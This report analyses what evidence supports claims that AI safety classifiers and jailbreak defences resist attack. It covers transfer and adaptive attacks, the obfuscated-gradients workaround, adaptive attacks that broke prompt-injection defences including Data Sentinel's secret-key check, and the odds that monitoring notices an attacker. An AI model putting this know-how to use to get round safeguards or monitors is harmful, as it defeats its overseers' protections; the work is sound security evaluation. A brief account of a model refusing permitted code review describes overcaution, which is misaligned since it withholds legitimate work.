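For the pure transfer attack, the researchers should choose the final candidate using only the surrogate, by a rule they fix in advance. STACK, RAILS and the attack on GPT-5 all used results from the target to choose a candidate, a combination of surrogates or a setting. Real attackers may do the same, but then the graph should include those queries and the attack counts as mixed.

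The experiment would also need more requests than STACK had and several independent runs of each search. It should report the average run as well as the best. With 179 requests per attack and success rates near 50%, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 15 points. Detecting a five-point gap would take nearly 1,600 independent requests per attack, though comparing the attacks request by request could reduce that number.

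## What a claim that a hidden safeguard resists attack can rest on

Developers and outside testers usually have much narrower evidence than a full comparison of direct, transfer and mixed attacks would provide. A developer that says its hidden safeguard resists attack may be making any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still break the safeguard |
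|---|---|---|
| Known attacks fail | Published attacks run at full strength, with a stated judge and set of requests | An attack adapted to this safeguard |
| Transferred attacks fail | Surrogates ranging from close relatives to unrelated models, with final candidates picked without the target's help | A better surrogate, or a search on the target |
| Direct search fails within a stated budget | The search method, its feedback, and the queries, flags and hours it used | A larger budget or a better method |
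| Attack fails even when the attacker knows the design | Testers who have the design, preferably with the weights, and who adapt their attacks to it | An attack that the testers did not think of |

An attacker who knows a safeguard's design can still run published attacks, work on a surrogate or query the target. If everything this attacker could try fails, then everything a less informed attacker could try on the same budget fails too. But a safeguard that resists less informed attackers may still fail against someone who knows the design, because that knowledge makes further attacks possible.

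Earlier experiments show that a system can resist some attacks but not others. The pipeline McKenzie and colleagues built withstood three standard attacks on the weapons requests but not their own attack. Nearly all transferred images failed against the ImageNet target that Suya and colleagues tested, while direct attacks nearly always worked. UK AISI's search succeeded where random search with the same feedback had failed.

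Testers who know a safeguard's design may still miss its weakness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one successful attack shows that a defence fails, while its developer has to show that no attack succeeds. A mathematical proof could do that, but it would have to specify which changes the attacker may make. For images, researchers can limit how much each pixel changes. Text has no agreed equivalent, so claims that safety classifiers resist attack rest on failed attempts to break them.

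### Defences that only hid the signal

A failed attack is weak evidence that a safeguard is secure if the attack was working badly. Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences for image classifiers that a major machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018. The developers of all nine claimed resistance to attackers with white-box access. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless for guiding an attack but left the classifier's mistakes in place.

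Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few levels before classifying the image. Most tiny changes disappear in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and a search that follows the gradient makes no progress. But a slightly larger change pushes a pixel to the next level and can still fool the classifier.

Athalye and colleagues got around such defences by using a stand-in for the step that hid the signal. If the defence computes f(g(x)), where g is the added step and g(x) is close to x, the attacker runs the real g but ignores it when working out how to change the image:

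gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, measured at g(x).

This surrogate stands in for one component instead of a whole model. To attack defences that added randomness, the researchers averaged over many random draws. Their attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly, under the conditions that each defence's developers had set. One of the two remaining defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and that classifier still got 47% of images right under attack.

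A service that returns only verdicts, without scores, also hides the signal that guides an attack but doesn't correct the safeguard's mistakes. The attackers of 2018 had the weights and could calculate a replacement for that signal, while an outsider has to estimate one by sending queries. Hiding scores therefore slows an outsider down, as the extraction experiments also showed.

The researchers also list signs that a test is misleading. One is that an attack with less access does better than one with more. An attacker with more access could run the same attack, so they should do at least as well. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues' results on Llama 2 are a loose example, because attacking half of the model worked better than attacking all of it.

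### Success rates before and after adaptation

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that tests of language-model defences are worse than tests of image classifiers were a decade earlier. Researchers often reuse a fixed list of old attacks, or run a general-purpose search without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using the method they thought most likely to work against each.

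| Type of defence | Defences | Result of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Success rates above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 100%, every case tested, and 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three and 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tested, and 95% |

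Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% with a benchmark's fixed attacks to 96%. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

The filters most closely resemble the safety classifiers in a closed system, and one of them, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. However, the automated search received each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, so the filter results don't show how well the search would do with verdicts alone. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

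The researchers also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. The study is therefore strong evidence against the claim that a defence resists adapted attacks, but it does little to test a developer's more limited claim that attacks require a lot of computing power.

Automated attacks missed some weaknesses too. The team ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while for each test at least one participant succeeded. This compares hundreds of people with a single program, so it doesn't show that a typical person does better. But a developer who has tried only automated search has not ruled out a successful attack.

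### The dispute over secrecy

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many people have to know a design to build and use it, and replacing it after a leak is expensive. A key is short and easy to replace, and a modern 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. Nasr and colleagues apply the same principle by assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works.

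One objection is that a safety classifier has no equivalent of a cryptographic key. Its weights come closest, since they are secret and the developer can replace them by retraining. But a retrained classifier may still make the old one's mistakes, which an attacker could exploit, whereas changing a key makes everything the attacker learned about the old key useless.

The evidence is mixed on whether an attack that works on one version of a classifier will work on another. In Leong's small test, texts that fooled one version rarely fooled others. But in the May 2026 study, UK AISI's attack still got past Anthropic's latest classifier, despite any changes Anthropic had made by then. A text that works on many requests may exploit a more general weakness than one optimized for a single request, which could explain why it survives an update.

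Adding a real secret doesn't solve the problem either. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign that the text has taken control. Nasr and colleagues bypassed this check in every case without guessing the key, because their text changed the model's task in a way the check did not detect. A secret key may therefore protect a detector less than it protects a well-encrypted message, which can't be read without the key unless the cipher is broken.

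MELON provides a rare measurement of how much it helps to keep a defence's design secret. The defence runs a system a second time with the user's request replaced by a hidden harmless one, and flags any action that occurs in both runs. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when they didn't account for this check, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks still succeeded. This result covers one defence on one open model, and secrecy could matter more for a stronger defence that attackers rarely beat without knowing its design.

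The objection is correct that classifiers have no equivalent of a cryptographic key, but this is also a reason not to rely on secrecy, because if the design leaks, the developer has nothing it can easily change.

A more practical argument is that secrecy makes attacks more expensive and gives the developer time to notice them. The added expense can be small, as UK AISI's query fees showed. The number of queries matters more, because each one gives the developer another chance to detect the attack.

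Suppose the developer has a chance h of noticing an attacker each time the classifier flags a query. If those chances are independent, the attacker stays unnoticed through F flags with probability

(1 − h)^F.

Let h be the chance that any one flag leads the developer to notice the attack. If a search like UK AISI's triggered 66,000 flags, the developer would notice 95% of such searches with an h of only 1 in 22,000. For a transfer attack that triggered 40 flags, h would have to be about 7%. The chances won't be independent, since a monitor that misses an attacker's first thousand flags may be unable to detect that attacker's method at all. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that secrecy helps most when attackers have no good surrogate and the developer uses batch-level monitoring. Secrecy helps little if nobody looks at the flags until the search is over.

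Secrecy also limits outside scrutiny. Athalye and colleagues traced seven defences to a common flaw because they could rebuild and examine them. Someone testing a closed system may learn only that an attempt failed, not which layer stopped it or why. Outsiders also find it hard to check repairs, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI made after UK AISI's attack.

If a developer keeps everything about its safeguards secret, other developers also can't learn from them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI says that companies with weak safeguards could fix them with methods that competitors already use and have described publicly.

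A developer can follow Kerckhoffs's principle without publishing its classifier. The principle requires a safeguard to withstand attackers who know its design, so a company can keep the weights private and still test against people who have that knowledge. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defence in the system. The public then has to trust the testers' account, which is much stronger evidence if it states what they knew and what they were allowed to try.

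### No successes in 1,000 trials

FAR.AI's leaderboard tests, published in July 2026, illustrate what a result of zero can support. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced attacker on the team put together another 500. FAR.AI tried all 1,500 on each model, using small sets of requests to discard weak attacks early. The 75% bar for a universal jailbreak applied to the final round, which had 72 requests in each domain, such as chemical weapons.

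| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

If each random attack has a chance p of being a universal jailbreak, the chance of finding none in n independent attacks is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that result would occur only 5% of the time:

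(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 1,000 attacks, this gives about 0.3%, so anyone who kept drawing attacks the same way would probably find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in fewer than three of every 1,000 tries.

A success rate of 0.3% would still mean more than 300,000 working jailbreaks, because the 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. FAR.AI also divided its random attacks roughly evenly among 23 basic strategies, or about 43 each. With no successes in 43 attempts, any single strategy could still have a success rate as high as about 7%.

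The bound doesn't cover attacks chosen in another way. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's, although both sets used the same techniques. If the expert's 500 failed attacks on Fable 5 were a random sample of everything that person might try, they would give a bound of about 0.6%, but it wouldn't cover another expert, who might have better ideas. FAR.AI left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack to the target's responses, including UK AISI's and STACK, because running them at this scale would have cost too much.

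The judging rule further limits what the zeros mean. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the automated judge had missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly passed 2.3% of failures. An attack with a true success rate α would therefore have an expected measured rate of

0.764 × α + 0.023 × (1 − α).

For the measured rate to reach 75%, α would have to be about 98%. In biology, the judge missed a third of real successes, so even a perfect attack would have an average measured rate of 67%.

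This calculation probably understates the test's sensitivity. FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, so the judge must miss fewer of the answers that strong attacks produce. The miss rates also come entirely from Grok and Gemini, because the sample contained no real successes on the Anthropic and OpenAI models. Even so, an attack that worked on 80% of requests could easily have failed to qualify.

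The $14,000 figure has the same limits. It estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend on average if the rate were at its upper bound. A different kind of search can have a very different price. UK AISI's search against an earlier Anthropic system cost $330, though that figure covers only query fees.

The leaderboard therefore supports a fairly strong version of the claim that known attacks fail, one that covers both old and new combinations of known techniques. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The leaderboard does not test transferred attacks, adaptive direct search or attackers who know the design.

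More determined testing has usually found weaknesses. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, Davies reported that the team had found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model it tested, though newer safeguards took far more effort to break.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

The difference between a narrow and a universal jailbreak became a subject of public dispute in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. The US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. To comply, Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details, but the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak.

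Anthropic replied that this jailbreak was narrow, meaning that it obtains some information in specific circumstances. The company defines a universal jailbreak as one that bypasses the safeguards very broadly and unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. It said the reported technique had identified only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request, agreed that the model was doing ordinary defensive work. In her account, quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The government's reasoning is not public in the same detail, so these descriptions come mainly from one side.

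In its statement on Fable 5, Anthropic said that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but that someone would probably find one eventually. It aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or make them require a lot of resources, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring, for which it keeps customer data for 30 days. The claim is therefore only that direct search failed within a limited amount of testing, with detection as a backup. The statement doesn't include the number of queries or how much the testers knew about the design. People had also spent thousands of hours testing Anthropic's earlier classifiers before UK AISI's automated search got past them.

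AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of tests, according to Anthropic figures cited by the security company F5. The classifier also flagged some legitimate coding requests. The test result is evidence about one known attack, and even a claim about known attacks depends on what counts as success. Hall's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (2026) reports that the security company 0DIN counted 11 older jailbreaks that still worked on Fable 5 at launch, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on either model.

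The word "universal" has no fixed meaning either. Anthropic's first paid trial required success on every test question, but FAR.AI did not require this. Anthropic has since acknowledged that there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and it has begun developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.
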